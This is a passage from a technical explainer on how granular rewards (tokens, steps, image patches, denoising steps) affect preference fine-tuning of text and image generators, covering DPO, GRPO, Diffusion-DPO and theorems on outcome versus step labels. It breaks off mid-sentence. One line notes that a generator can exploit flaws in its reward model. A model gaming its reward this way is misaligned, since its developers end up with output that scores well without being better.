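# Fine-grained versus whole-output rewards in preference fine-tuning of generative models

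## How a model learns from one score for a whole output

After a generative model (one that produces text, images or video) has learned from a large general dataset, developers can use preference fine-tuning to make it produce more of what people prefer. The training data is mostly comparisons, in which a rater sees two outputs for the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers can turn these comparisons into a whole-output reward, which is one score or preference label for a complete answer, image or video. They can also collect localised rewards, which score part of an output, such as one step of a calculation or one region of a picture. The granularity of the feedback is the size of the unit that receives its own reward. Finer granularity could make training more precise, but the labels tend to cost more, and judgements of small parts introduce their own errors.

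The case for smaller units rests on credit assignment, the problem of working out which parts of an output caused its score. *ToPO* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this problem with two images for the prompt "a robot with the number 42 on its chest". The digits are legible in image A and smeared in image B. The images also differ in pose, lighting and background, which the prompt doesn't specify. A rater picks A solely because of the digits, but the dataset records only that A won.

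### From comparisons to a single number

A preference dataset is a list of triples: a prompt $x$, a preferred output $y_w$ and a rejected output $y_l$. To learn from it, developers need some account of how choices relate to quality, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that every output has a hidden score $r$, and that the chance of a rater preferring one output to another depends only on the gap between their scores:

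$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two outputs with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred. If one scores 1 point higher, it has about a 73% chance of being preferred, and if it scores 2 points higher, about 88%. As Lambert (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, adding the same constant to every score doesn't change these probabilities, so a score has meaning only relative to other scores.

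A reward model is a network that estimates $r$. For text, it is typically a language model with a small extra layer that converts the network's internal state at the last token (a word or part of one) into one number. Developers fit it by minimising $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over the dataset, which pushes the preferred output's score above the rejected one's. Image reward models follow the same pattern. PickScore, for instance, was trained on a large set of human comparisons between images and gives each image one score that covers both visual quality and match to the prompt.

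A reward model trained on many thousands of image pairs may well learn that images with smeared digits lose, but it still outputs only one number for each image. *Seeing What Matters* (Ni, Liang and colleagues, 2025) argues that visual reward models generally have this problem. Even when they can detect fine detail, their scalar output collapses the spatial evidence into a single value.

### One advantage for every token

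With a reward model in hand, developers can train the generator by reinforcement learning. They sample outputs from it, score them, and raise the probability of the outputs that scored well. The standard objective, in the form that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give it, is

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

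Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model being trained, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from before this stage, and KL measures how much their probabilities differ. The penalty, with strength $\beta$, keeps the model's outputs close to the kind the reward model scores accurately.

A raw reward of, say, 0.7 is hard to use without knowing what was normal for that prompt. Training therefore works with an advantage, which measures how much better an output scored than the average alternative. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, gets the average by brute sampling. The developer draws a group of $G$ outputs for the same prompt, scores each one, and computes

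$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Leaving out the KL penalty and a clipping rule that limits the size of each update, output $i$ then contributes the following to the gradient, the direction in which training moves the model's parameters:

$$\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|} A_i\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})$$

The sum runs over tokens $t$, but $A_i$ has no index $t$, so every token in the output gets the same multiplier, with the same sign and weight. How far each token's probability moves still varies, because the gradients differ. The older method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains a second network to predict the expected reward from each token onward, which gives some token-level variation. GRPO drops that network, which saves memory. *DeepSeekMath* adds that a reward arriving only at the last token makes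 it hard to train a predictor that is accurate at every token.

*From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, calls an equal split of the score across tokens a crude approximation that works for shorter outputs. The *DeepSeekMath* runs capped outputs at 1,024 tokens, but Zhang puts the average output of DeepSeek-R1 on the 2025 AIME mathematics competition at about 23,000 tokens, all of which would share one number under GRPO. *Beyond Uniform Credit* (2026) measures how removing spans of text from a solution changes the probability of the right answer. By this measure, chains of calculation were 11 times as important as scaffolding phrases, and 3.5% of spans were distractors whose removal made the right answer more likely. An equal split reinforces these distractors too if the solution is correct.

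### Direct preference optimisation

Reinforcement learning of this kind is expensive. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) lists the drawbacks: every update needs fresh samples from the current model, several large networks have to sit in memory, and the generator can exploit flaws in the reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) avoids both the sampling and the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the objective above, whose best possible solution has a known form:

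$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

$Z(x)$ is a normalising constant that nobody can compute in practice, since it sums over all possible outputs. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the $Z(x)$ terms cancel. What remains is a loss that involves nothing but the model, its frozen reference and the preference pairs:

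$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

The model's own log-ratio, $\hat r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$, serves as the implicit reward. Each update raises the log-probability of the preferred output $y_w$ and lowers that of the rejected output $y_l$, scaling both gradients by the same coefficient, $\beta\,\sigma(\hat r(x,y_l) - \hat r(x,y_w))$. This coefficient is large when the model ranks the pair incorrectly and shrinks as the ranking improves. At the start of training, the model equals its reference, so both implicit rewards are zero and every pair has the same coefficient, $\beta/2$.

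The probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its log-ratio is a sum over tokens. Li, Huzhang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Transport-Based Token Weighting scheme for Enhanced Preference Optimization*, observe that DPO gives each term in this sum a weight of 1. If the preferred answer has 300 tokens and the rejected one 200, their total weights are therefore 300 and 200. Preferred answers in their data are usually longer, and Li and colleagues identify this imbalance as the cause of the known tendency of DPO-trained models to write longer answers that are no better.

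### Denoising an image, with one reward at the end

Most current image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in a series of denoising steps rather than producing tokens one after another. To save computation, the widely used design from *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021) runs this process on a compressed version of the image, called the latent. A separate pretrained network converts images to latents and back. The latent is a grid of 64 by 64 locations in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 128 by 128 in the larger SDXL. Cross-attention layers bring in the prompt by linking locations in the grid to words.

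Training runs the process backwards. Take the latent $z_0$ of a real image, draw Gaussian noise $\varepsilon$, and mix them:

$$z_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\, z_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\varepsilon$$

The constant $\bar\alpha_t$ falls as $t$ rises, so $z_t$ is almost pure noise when $t$ is large. The network takes $z_t$, $t$ and the prompt $c$ as input and predicts the noise. Its loss is the squared error $\|\varepsilon - \varepsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)\|^2$. To generate an output, the model starts from noise and repeatedly removes the noise it predicts. Xu and colleagues note that pose and layout settle in the early, noisy steps of generation, while details such as digits take shape later. Flow-matching models, a newer family, predict the direction in which to move $z_t$ instead of the noise, but follow the same scheme.

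GRPO also applies to models that generate images by denoising if each denoising step is treated as an action. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) does this for flow-matching models, with a reward of zero at every step except the last, when the finished image is scored. Suppose a developer samples four images of a robot that should show "42" and scores them with the paper's text-rendering reward. This reward is one minus the ratio of character edits needed to the length of the requested text, with a minimum of zero. Image A shows "42" and scores 1. Image B shows a smear and scores 0. The other two show "47" and "12" and score 0.5 each. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.35, so A gets an advantage of about +1.41, B gets about −1.41, and the other two get 0.

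A's +1.41 then applies at all ten denoising steps that Liu and colleagues use in training. *Principled RL for Flow Matching Emerges from the Chunk-level Policy Optimization* (2025) also notes that the value is the same at every step. Within a step, the log-probability of the new latent is a sum of equally weighted terms over locations, so the sky behind the robot receives the same +1.41 as the digits.

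A single score per image can still teach a very local skill such as legible lettering. With one reward per image, Liu and colleagues raised the text-rendering accuracy of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium from 59% to 92%. The conditions were favourable, because a fixed rule computed the reward, the reward measured only the text, and every training prompt asked for a sign with some words on it. A human preference mixes many considerations, and the accuracy of letters or digits is only one of them.

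### Diffusion-DPO

DPO needs the probability of a whole output, which cannot feasibly be computed for a diffusion model because a great many denoising paths can end in the same image. Diffusion-DPO, developed by Wallace and colleagues, uses Jensen's inequality to replace the intractable loss with an upper bound that needs only the probabilities of single denoising steps (summarised in *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance*, 2026). Each step is a Gaussian whose variance is the same for the model and the reference. The log-ratio for a step therefore reduces to a difference of squared errors in predicting noise (Wang, Wang and colleagues, *Geometry-Aware Preference Optimization for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, 2026).

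Write $e_\theta(x,s,t)$ for the model's squared error on image $x$ at latent location $s$ and step $t$, and $e_{\mathrm{ref}}(x,s,t)$ for the reference's. The model's improvement over the reference on an image is

$$I_t(x) = \sum_{s} \big[e_{\mathrm{ref}}(x,s,t) - e_\theta(x,s,t)\big]$$

and the loss for a preferred image $x_w$ and a rejected image $x_l$ is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,\omega_t\,[I_t(x_w) - I_t(x_l)]\big)\big]$$

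The factor $\omega_t$ follows a fixed schedule over steps and is the same for every pair. In practice, each update uses one randomly drawn step for a given pair, which amounts to averaging over steps in the long run. The preference label only determines which image is $x_w$. All locations inside $I_t$ count equally.

For the robots, training therefore makes the model better at denoising everything in A and worse at denoising everything in B. If the digits cover an 8 by 8 block of a 64 by 64 grid, they supply 64 of 4,096 terms, or about 1.6%. The other 98.4% train the model to favour A's pose, lighting and background, which the rater did not care about. This effect partly cancels across many pairs, since the next winner will have a different background. The equal split then makes training less efficient, because each pair carries more noise than necessary. The effect does not cancel when an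 irrelevant feature tends to accompany the relevant one, so if legible digits appear mostly in close-ups, the model will learn to make close-ups.

There are further weaknesses in the comparison itself, and they matter later when a localised method claims to beat Diffusion-DPO.

- The loss depends only on the gap between the two images. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-SDPO*, tracked both sides while training Stable Diffusion 1.5 and found that the gap widened as intended while the errors on preferred and rejected images both tended to rise. The model was getting worse at A, and worse still at B.
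- The final label may not fit every step. *Refining Alignment Framework for Diffusion Models with Intermediate-Step Preference Ranking* (2025) compared noisy intermediate images using two automatic scores and found that their order does not always match that of the finished images.
- The squared error treats all directions of change alike, including those that lead away from anything resembling a natural image. Wang and colleagues trained a small diffusion model on points around a circle in 32 dimensions and then expressed a preference for the right half. DPO moved the samples to the right, and many of them off the circle.

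### Units that can receive their own reward

Instead of scoring the whole output, a developer can attach a reward to any of the following:

- a token of text
- a span, meaning a run of tokens such as a phrase or a sentence
- a reasoning step, one move in a worked solution
- a patch, a fixed square of an image or of its latent grid
- an object or region, whose outline follows the content, such as the robot's chest plate
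- a video segment, a stretch of consecutive frames
- a denoising step, covering the whole latent at one stage of generation

Most of these can be divided more finely or more coarsely. For language models that act over many exchanges with tools or websites, Zhang also counts the turn, which holds one complete response. *Token-Level Video Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares assigning credit to frames, to windows of 7 by 7 and 3 by 3 latent cells, and to single cells. At first glance, whole-output rewards seem least suited to video. According to the survey *Video Generation Models* (2026), most reward signals for video score the entire clip and respond only weakly to a momentary failure.

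A rater can point to a bad token or a malformed hand in a finished output, but not to a bad denoising step, because no part of the image comes from a single step. The score for a step has to come from a model that can evaluate noisy, half-formed latents, or be inferred from the final result.

### Judging parts, and spreading one judgement over them

Papers use "fine-grained" for two operations that supply quite different information. In the first, a rater or a model scores each part of the output separately, such as the digits and then the left hand. Process reward models, which score each step of a solution, are an example. The second operation keeps the single whole-output judgement and spreads it unevenly over the parts, using a set of weights called an allocation map.

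Suppose that the winning robot has a malformed left hand, which the rater overlooked or forgave. Separate judgements could give the digits a positive reward and the hand a negative one. An allocation map cannot do this. In the method of Ni and colleagues, the advantage at position $p$ of image $i$ is

$$A_i^p = M(p)\,A_i$$

where $M(p)$ is a non-negative weight from a pretrained vision network. If $A_i$ is positive, every part of the image gets a positive push, the bad hand included. A good map makes the push on the hand small. Ni and colleagues regard the constant sign as an advantage, since it avoids conflicting updates within one sample. Xu and colleagues put the division of labour clearly for DPO: the preference label fixes the direction of the update, and the weights determine only where and when it lands. The same operation exists for text. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization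 with Attention* (2026) multiplies each token's gradient by a weight, with the preferred answer still pushed up throughout and the rejected one down.

Spreading one score over the parts of an output needs no new labels, so the expense is mostly computation, and the typical error is giving a part too much or too little weight. Judging each part separately adds new evidence about quality, which somebody has to pay for, and a mistaken judgement can train the model away from a good part. A method that attaches a number to every token may be doing either. For example, Lambert describes outcome reward models, which score a solution by whether its final answer is right. A common version outputs a prediction at every token, but its training copies the one final label onto all of the tokens, so a faulty step in a solution that ends correctly is labelled "correct".

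The number of qualities a reward scores is independent of how finely it divides the output. VideoAlign, a video reward model that Ni and colleagues use, rates a whole clip for visual quality, motion quality and match to the text. A similar model for images might rate robot A high on prompt match and middling on beauty. Those ratings give more information than the rater's choice alone, since they suggest that A won on prompt match. But each rating still covers the entire image, so a training method that uses them unchanged will adjust the sky as strongly as the digits. Conversely, a rater could grade prompt match alone, patch by patch.

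## Deciding whether finer feedback could help

A whole-output label carries some information about every part. If image A beat image B, each part of A is slightly more likely to be better than the matching part of B, because good parts help an image to win. Separate judgements of the parts are worth collecting only if they are more accurate than assuming that every part of the winner is better, and by enough to justify their cost. Two calculations show how reliable the separate judgements have to be. Both assume that the quality of an output is the sum of the qualities of its parts. That assumption often fails, and the theoretical results later in this section depend heavily on it.

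### What one label reveals about a part

Suppose two outputs for the same prompt differ in $n$ parts. Let $d_k$ be the amount by which part $k$ is better in the first output than in the second. Assume the differences are independent and follow the same normal distribution with mean zero, so the parts are equally important. The rater prefers the first output if the sum $S = d_1 + \dots + d_n$ is positive. A developer who copies this label onto every part is right about part $k$ whenever $d_k$ and $S$ have the same sign.

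Each part supplies $1/n$ of the variance of $S$, so the correlation between $d_k$ and $S$ is $\rho = 1/\sqrt{n}$. Two normal variables with this correlation behave like the shadows of a randomly pointing arrow on two axes that meet at an angle of $\arccos\rho$. The signs differ only when the arrow points into one of two wedges, which together fill a fraction $\arccos(\rho)/\pi$ of the circle. The chance that the inherited label is right is therefore

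$$P(\text{agree}) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arcsin\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}$$

The inherited label is correct for about 65% of parts when the output has 5 parts, 58% when it has 16 and 54% when it has 64. Local labels are more accurate only if their error rate is below about 35%, 42% and 46% respectively. With 64 parts, a grader barely better than a coin toss would match the inherited label's accuracy.

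The formula is exact only for normal differences. If each part is simply better or worse by a fixed amount, the agreement for 5 parts is 69% instead of 65%. Two other departures matter more in practice:

- Parts are rarely equally important. If one part supplies a share $s$ of the variance of $S$, then $\sqrt{s}$ replaces $1/\sqrt{n}$ in the formula. Suppose the digits on the robot's chest account for 90% of the variance and four other parts for 2.5% each. The rater's choice then matches the better digits about 90% of the time, and a local label for the digits has to be wrong less than 10% of the time to improve on it. For each of the other parts the agreement is only 55%, but the rater cares little about them.
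- Parts tend to be good or bad together. If every pair of differences has a correlation of 0.3, the agreement for 16 parts rises from 58% to about 70%, and the break-even error rate falls to 30%.

Both departures make the whole-output label more informative about the parts that matter, so independent and equal parts are close to the best case for finer feedback. A developer can also skip the model and measure how often overall preferences agree with careful judgements of the parts. A few hundred pairs labelled both ways would give a rough estimate.

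Local labels are more accurate, but covering a whole output takes more of them. *The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, 2026) gives a standard correction for random label errors, in which an error rate of $e$ multiplies the useful signal in a label by $(1-2e)^2$. With 16 parts, the inherited label has an error rate of 42% and a factor of about 0.026. A local label that is wrong 20% of the time has a factor of 0.36, so it gives about as much information about its part as 14 whole-output labels would. But one whole-output label covers all 16 parts, while covering them locally takes 16 judgements. If a rater needs as long to judge a part as to judge the whole image, both methods yield roughly the same information for the same rating time. This comparison slightly favours local labels, because the inherited label is wrong mostly about parts that barely differ. In this additive model, then, local labels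 are more efficient when each takes less time than a whole-output label or when their error rate is well below 20%.

### How the other parts disturb each update

The second calculation concerns reinforcement learning. Take a single parameter that affects only part $k$, and let $g_k$ be the derivative of the log-probability of whatever the model chose for that part. Part $k$ earns a reward $r_k$ with mean $\mu_k$ and variance $v$, the parts are independent, and the whole-output reward is $R = r_1 + \dots + r_n$. Training with $R$, minus its average, gives the update

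$$g_k\,(R - \mathbb{E}R) = g_k\,(r_k - \mu_k) + g_k \sum_{j \neq k} (r_j - \mu_j)$$

The first term is the update that a perfect local reward would give. The second term averages to zero, because the other parts' rewards have nothing to do with the choice at part $k$. Whole-output training therefore moves the parameter in the right direction on average. The cost is extra variance of

$$\mathbb{E}[g_k^2]\,(n-1)\,v$$

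which grows in proportion to the number of other parts.

As a simple example, suppose the model is equally likely to choose a good or a bad version of each part, and a good version earns 1 and a bad one 0. Then $g_k$ is $+1/2$ or $-1/2$, and the local update is always $1/4$. With the whole-output reward, the update still averages $1/4$, but its standard deviation is $\sqrt{n-1}/4$. The standard deviation is therefore nearly four times the average for 16 parts and nearly eight times for 64.

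Now let the local reward be noisy too. If its random error has variance $s^2$ and does not depend on what the model chose, it adds $\mathbb{E}[g_k^2]\,s^2$ to the variance of the update. Local rewards are still better as long as

$$s^2 < (n-1)\,v$$

or, put differently, as long as the standard deviation of the error is less than $\sqrt{n-1}$ times that of the true local reward. If the whole-output reward has noise of its own, the local reward can tolerate that much more variance.

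If a grader outputs only "good" or "bad", an error rate of $e$ multiplies the average update by $1-2e$ but doesn't change the typical size of an update. Comparing the square of the average update with the mean squared update for both kinds of reward gives a break-even error rate of $\frac{1}{2}(1 - 1/\sqrt{n})$.

| Equal, independent parts | Whole-output label agrees with local preference | Break-even error, preference labels | Noise from other parts, as a multiple of the signal | Break-even error, good/bad rewards |
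|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 65% | 35% | 2.0 | 28% |
| 16 | 58% | 42% | 3.9 | 38% |
| 64 | 54% | 46% | 7.9 | 44% |

The limits are tighter for reinforcement learning because its whole-output reward is a sum that keeps its magnitude, whereas a preference label keeps only the sign. GRPO's division by the standard deviation rescales signal and noise together, so part $k$ still accounts for only $1/n$ of the variance of the advantage.

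Averaging over about $n$ times as many outputs brings the noise back to a comparable level without local labels. This is practical when a program computes the reward, but much less so when people supply it. Flow-GRPO's lettering reward largely avoided the problem because the rest of the picture added no reward noise.

### Errors that repeat and parts that interact

In these calculations, local noise is tolerable only if it is random. Errors that depend on what the model produced can teach it the wrong thing. Suppose a patch grader gives 0.9 to a crisp but wrong digit and 0.6 to a correct but slightly soft one. Training will then favour crisp wrong digits, and more samples will make the model learn this mistake more reliably, because they reduce the random scatter around the average update. But a grader that scores every version of a part 0.2 too high does no harm, because subtracting the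 average removes the offset.

Systematic errors also accumulate faster than random ones. When 64 patch scores are added together, independent random errors typically produce a total error 8 times that of one patch, while a bias shared by all the patches produces one 64 times as large. Whole-output raters have biases too, but a patch grader repeats its bias at every location. *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications* (Zhang, 2025) gives an example from robotics, where many systems reward a simulated robot at each step for reducing its straight-line distance to a target, which is misleading wherever no straight path exists. An error rate measured against careful human judgements doesn't distinguish random errors from systematic ones, so a developer also has to look at which parts the grader gets wrong. An experiment described in the discussion of video tests tolerance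 to label errors directly by flipping labels.

Both calculations also need each part to have a quality of its own. Often it doesn't:

- A robot can have two well-drawn hands that are both left hands. Each hand would pass on its own, and the fault lies only in the combination. No label for a single hand can be right, because whether a left hand is good depends on the other one.
- The digits "4" and "2" can both be legible and in the wrong order.
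- In a proof, a step can follow correctly from an earlier step that is false.

For qualities like these, including most of what people mean by composition, finer rewards lose information that the whole-output label had. Scoring a larger unit, such as the pair of hands, would recover it.

Interaction between parts can also strengthen the case for local labels. Suppose that an output counts as correct only if all $n$ parts are right, and that the model gets each part right independently 90% of the time. Getting part $k$ right then raises the chance of overall success by $0.9^{n-1}$, which is 0.21 for 16 parts and about 0.001 for 64. With 64 parts, the whole-output reward barely depends on whether part $k$ is right, even before considering noise from the other parts. A local label on part $k$ is equally informative however many other parts there are.

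Even then, the sum of the local scores can be a poor measure of the goal. Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, considers a chain of 100 steps with 99% accuracy at each step. On average 99 steps are correct, but if errors are independent, only about 37% of chains are correct throughout. A model that makes no errors in 95% of its chains and 20 errors in each of the rest also gets 99 steps right on average, but 95% of its chains are correct throughout. Summing the step scores would give both models the same average reward.

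### A theorem in favour of outcome labels

The toy calculations assume that a developer copies one label or reward onto every part of an output. A learning algorithm could instead compare many outputs to estimate which parts tend to go with high scores. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) proved in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that, under certain conditions, learning from total scores needs at most polynomially more data than learning from step scores, meaning that the data needed grows by at most a fixed power of the number of steps.

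Their setting is offline reinforcement learning, where the learner has a fixed dataset and cannot collect more. Each record is a trajectory, which is a sequence of $H$ steps. At each step there is a state $s$ (the situation so far) and an action $a$ (what the model does next). The learner sees all the states and actions but only one number for the trajectory, its total reward $R$. Four conditions hold:

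- The total is the sum of step rewards, $R = \sum_h r^*(s_h, a_h)$, and lies between 0 and 1.
- The process is Markov, so what happens after a state depends on that state and not on the route that led to it.
- The learner has a set $\mathcal{R}$ of candidate reward functions, and the true one, $r^*$, is in it.
- The dataset covers the states and actions that matter.

The last condition needs a precise measure. Let $\pi_{\text{off}}$ be the policy (the rule for choosing actions) that produced the data, and $\pi$ a policy that the learner wants to evaluate. Write $P_h(s,a \mid \pi)$ for the probability that $\pi$ is in state $s$ at step $h$ and takes action $a$ there. The state-action concentrability is the largest ratio between the two policies' probabilities:

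$$C_{\text{sa}}(\pi, \pi_{\text{off}}) = \max_{h,\,s,\,a}\; \frac{P_h(s,a \mid \pi)}{P_h(s,a \mid \pi_{\text{off}})}$$

The state-action ratio is small if the data contains a reasonable number of examples of everything $\pi$ does at each step. The trajectory ratio is more demanding because it compares the probabilities of whole trajectories, and it can be much larger. For example, with two actions at each of 20 steps and data from random choices, any fixed sequence of actions has a state-action ratio of 2 but a trajectory ratio of $2^{20}$, or about a million.

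The learner picks the candidate $\hat r$ whose step rewards, added up, best fit the recorded totals by least squares. Jia and colleagues show that with probability at least $1-\delta$, for every policy $\pi$,

$$|J_{\hat r}(\pi) - J(\pi)| \lesssim H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{sa}}(\pi,\pi_{\text{off}})\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{N}}$$

where $J(\pi)$ is the true expected total reward, $J_{\hat r}(\pi)$ is the estimate from the fitted step rewards, and $N$ is the number of trajectories. The symbol $\lesssim$ hides a constant. A developer can therefore fit $\hat r$ on half of the data, use it to fill in the missing step rewards on the other half, and run any offline algorithm that expects step rewards.

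Surprisingly, fitting the totals also constrains the individual steps, even though a fitted reward that is 1 too high early in a trajectory could be offset by one that is 1 too low later. The proof uses the Markov condition to rule this out. Suppose two routes lead into the same state, with an accumulated error of $+1$ on the first and $-1$ on the second. For the totals to be right, the later errors would have to sum to $-1$ after the first route and $+1$ after the second. But the continuation doesn't depend on the route, so the data will also contain trajectories that pair each route with the other's continuation. Their total errors would be $+2$ and $-2$, so least squares would not have produced this fit.

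Therefore, at every state that the data visits often, the error accumulated before that state must be nearly constant, and so must the error after it. States where this fails must be rare in the data, and $\pi$ can visit them at most $C_{\text{sa}}$ times as often as the data does. The partial errors thus stay under control from one step to the next along nearly all of $\pi$'s trajectories, which keeps the total error small. Jia and colleagues extend the argument to preference pairs, including DPO, though the bound then grows exponentially with the range of the rewards.

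This is a strong reason not to assume that step labels are necessary, but it applies less directly to language models than it may seem. If actions are tokens and the state is all the text so far, two different texts never arrive at the same state, so the mixtures the proof relies on don't exist. As Jia and colleagues point out, state-action coverage then essentially reduces to trajectory coverage. Diffusion models are closer to the theorem's setting in one respect, because the next denoising step depends only on the current latent, the step number and the prompt. A developer would still have to show that the coverage ratio is small.

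The theorem also concerns how much information the data contains. GRPO does not fit separate step rewards, so it may leave much of that information unused. Jia and colleagues suggest that any observed gap between step and outcome training probably comes from the algorithms.

*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a model that writes out its thoughts before predicting an outcome, and gives a lower bound on how much these thoughts must reveal about which steps are correct. The bound is useful when the predictions are accurate and step correctness largely determines the outcome. It weakens if training fails to reduce the prediction error, or if solutions often reach the right answer through wrong steps.

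### Results that point the other way

Several results show a larger disadvantage for outcome labels, but most of them don't contradict the theorem because they change one of the four conditions above.

Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, keep the additive reward and the coverage condition, and ask how large the polynomial factor is. They show that, ignoring logarithmic factors, getting within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy takes on the order of $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ trajectories with outcome labels, and compare this with $H^3/\varepsilon^2$ for step rewards. The difference is a factor of $H$, the number of steps, so a 50-step task could need about 50 times as many trajectories with outcome labels.

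Their hardest case resembles the toy model. Each step has one state and two actions, one slightly better than the other, and the label is a noisy version of the total reward. The environment is easy to learn, so the whole penalty comes from combining $H$ rewards into one number. The penalty is also consistent with the variance calculation, where whole-output training needed about $n$ times as many samples.

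Learning from whole-trajectory labels can take far more data when the reward is a product over steps instead of a sum, so that a trajectory succeeds only if every step does. In Ren and Xie's construction, only one hidden sequence of $H$ binary choices earns a reward, and the data comes from random choices. State-action coverage is still 2, but almost every label is zero, and a learner needs on the order of $2^H$ trajectories. With 20 steps, it needs more than 260,000 to get the expected shortfall below 1/8, where perfect performance is 1. With step labels, a single trajectory would reveal the whole sequence, since each label shows which of the two choices was right.

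Mathematical reasoning often resembles this product more than a sum. But the construction is much harder than typical fine-tuning, where the model starts with some ability. A model with 90% accuracy per step would complete 20 steps correctly about 12% of the time, so outcome training would have plenty of successes to use. Outcome labels are of little use when the model almost never succeeds, and developers can check for this by sampling outputs before paying for step labels.

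In online learning, the model generates new trajectories as it trains. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) show in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* that learning from outcome rewards also takes about a factor of $H$ more samples in this setting, if the environment has bounded coverability. This means that, at each step, some single distribution over states and actions covers every policy under consideration.

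They also construct a two-step problem whose rewards depend on $d$ features in a simple way. About $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ episodes are enough with step rewards, but the number needed with outcome rewards grows exponentially in $d$. The outcome reward is still the sum of the step rewards. However, the guarantee for step rewards here comes from the simple structure of the reward functions rather than from coverage, and adding the two rewards together destroys that structure. Outcome labels can therefore be inefficient even when the output is short.

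Emadi approaches the question through the fading influence of early steps. In this model, every step blurs the difference between a good and a bad past. If a step retains at most a fraction $\eta < 1$ of the statistical difference (measured by the chi-squared divergence), a difference of $\Delta^2$ at step $t$ shrinks to at most $\eta^{H-t}\Delta^2$ at the outcome. Detecting it from outcomes with a total error of at most $\epsilon$ takes at least

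$$\frac{(1-\epsilon)^2}{\eta^{H-t}\,\Delta^2}$$

samples, as long as $\eta^{H-t}\Delta^2$ is no greater than 1. With a million samples and $\Delta^2 = 0.1$, a learner could evaluate steps up to about 110 steps before the end if $\eta$ is 0.9, but only 32 if it is 0.7. Sampling larger groups of outputs, as GRPO does, offers limited relief. If the outcomes of continuations from the same point have a correlation of $\rho$, no number of them is worth more than $1/\rho$ independent ones.

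Unlike Jia and colleagues, Emadi bounds a test that uses only the outcome labels and doesn't exploit the visible intermediate steps. Emadi also places the setting outside their coverage condition, because concentrability grows exponentially with length. How much the bound matters in practice depends on the goal. If an early mistake has almost no effect on the final outcome, correcting it will do little to improve that outcome, although many small effects could add up. The bound matters more to a developer who wants valid reasoning as well as correct answers. Emadi finds that labelling some of the steps can be enough for that purpose. Spacing the labelled steps evenly is the best choice in the worst case if information fades at the same rate throughout.

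In his thesis, Guo claims a different kind of gap, for learning a verifier that judges whether a solution is right. For solutions with $n$ steps, outcome labels require about $n/\ln n$ times as many examples as step labels, or 6.7 times as many for 20 steps. This holds if two generators can give the same distribution of final answers and still reason differently. The result is compatible with that of Jia and colleagues because they learn a policy, not a verifier.

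The proof of the $n/\ln n$ factor is doubtful, however, because the two error bounds that Guo states for $T$ examples differ only by a ratio of logarithms, $\ln T/\ln(T/n)$. Guo's measurement is more useful. On the MATH benchmark of competition problems, where solutions averaged 14.3 steps, outcome labels needed 4.8 times as many examples as step labels to reach a verifier error of 15%.

| Result | How steps produce the outcome | Main difference from the Jia theorem | Extra cost of outcome labels |
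|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | Sum | None | At most a power of $H$ |
| Ren and Xie, summed rewards | Sum | None, but an exact rate | One factor of $H$ |
| Ren and Xie, all steps must succeed | Product | Rewards do not add up | Exponential in $H$ |
| Chen and colleagues, bounded coverability | Sum | Online learning | About one factor of $H$ |
| Chen and colleagues, two-step problem | Sum | Guarantee rests on reward structure, not coverage | Exponential in the number of features |
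| Emadi | Final state decides | Coverage fails, and the test uses outcomes alone | Exponential in distance from the end |
| Guo | Final answer decides | Learns a verifier, not a policy | 4.8 times on MATH |

A developer first needs to know how the parts of an output combine to determine its overall quality. If their contributions roughly add up and the data covers the parts well, outcome labels are less sample-efficient by roughly a factor of the number of parts, and cheap extra samples may make up for it. If every part must be right at once and the model rarely succeeds, outcome labels may contain almost nothing to learn from.

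### Step rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

Even accurate step rewards can make a model worse at the original task, because adding them changes what training maximises. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which additions are safe. Choose any function $\Phi(s)$ of the state, called a potential, and add to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ the term

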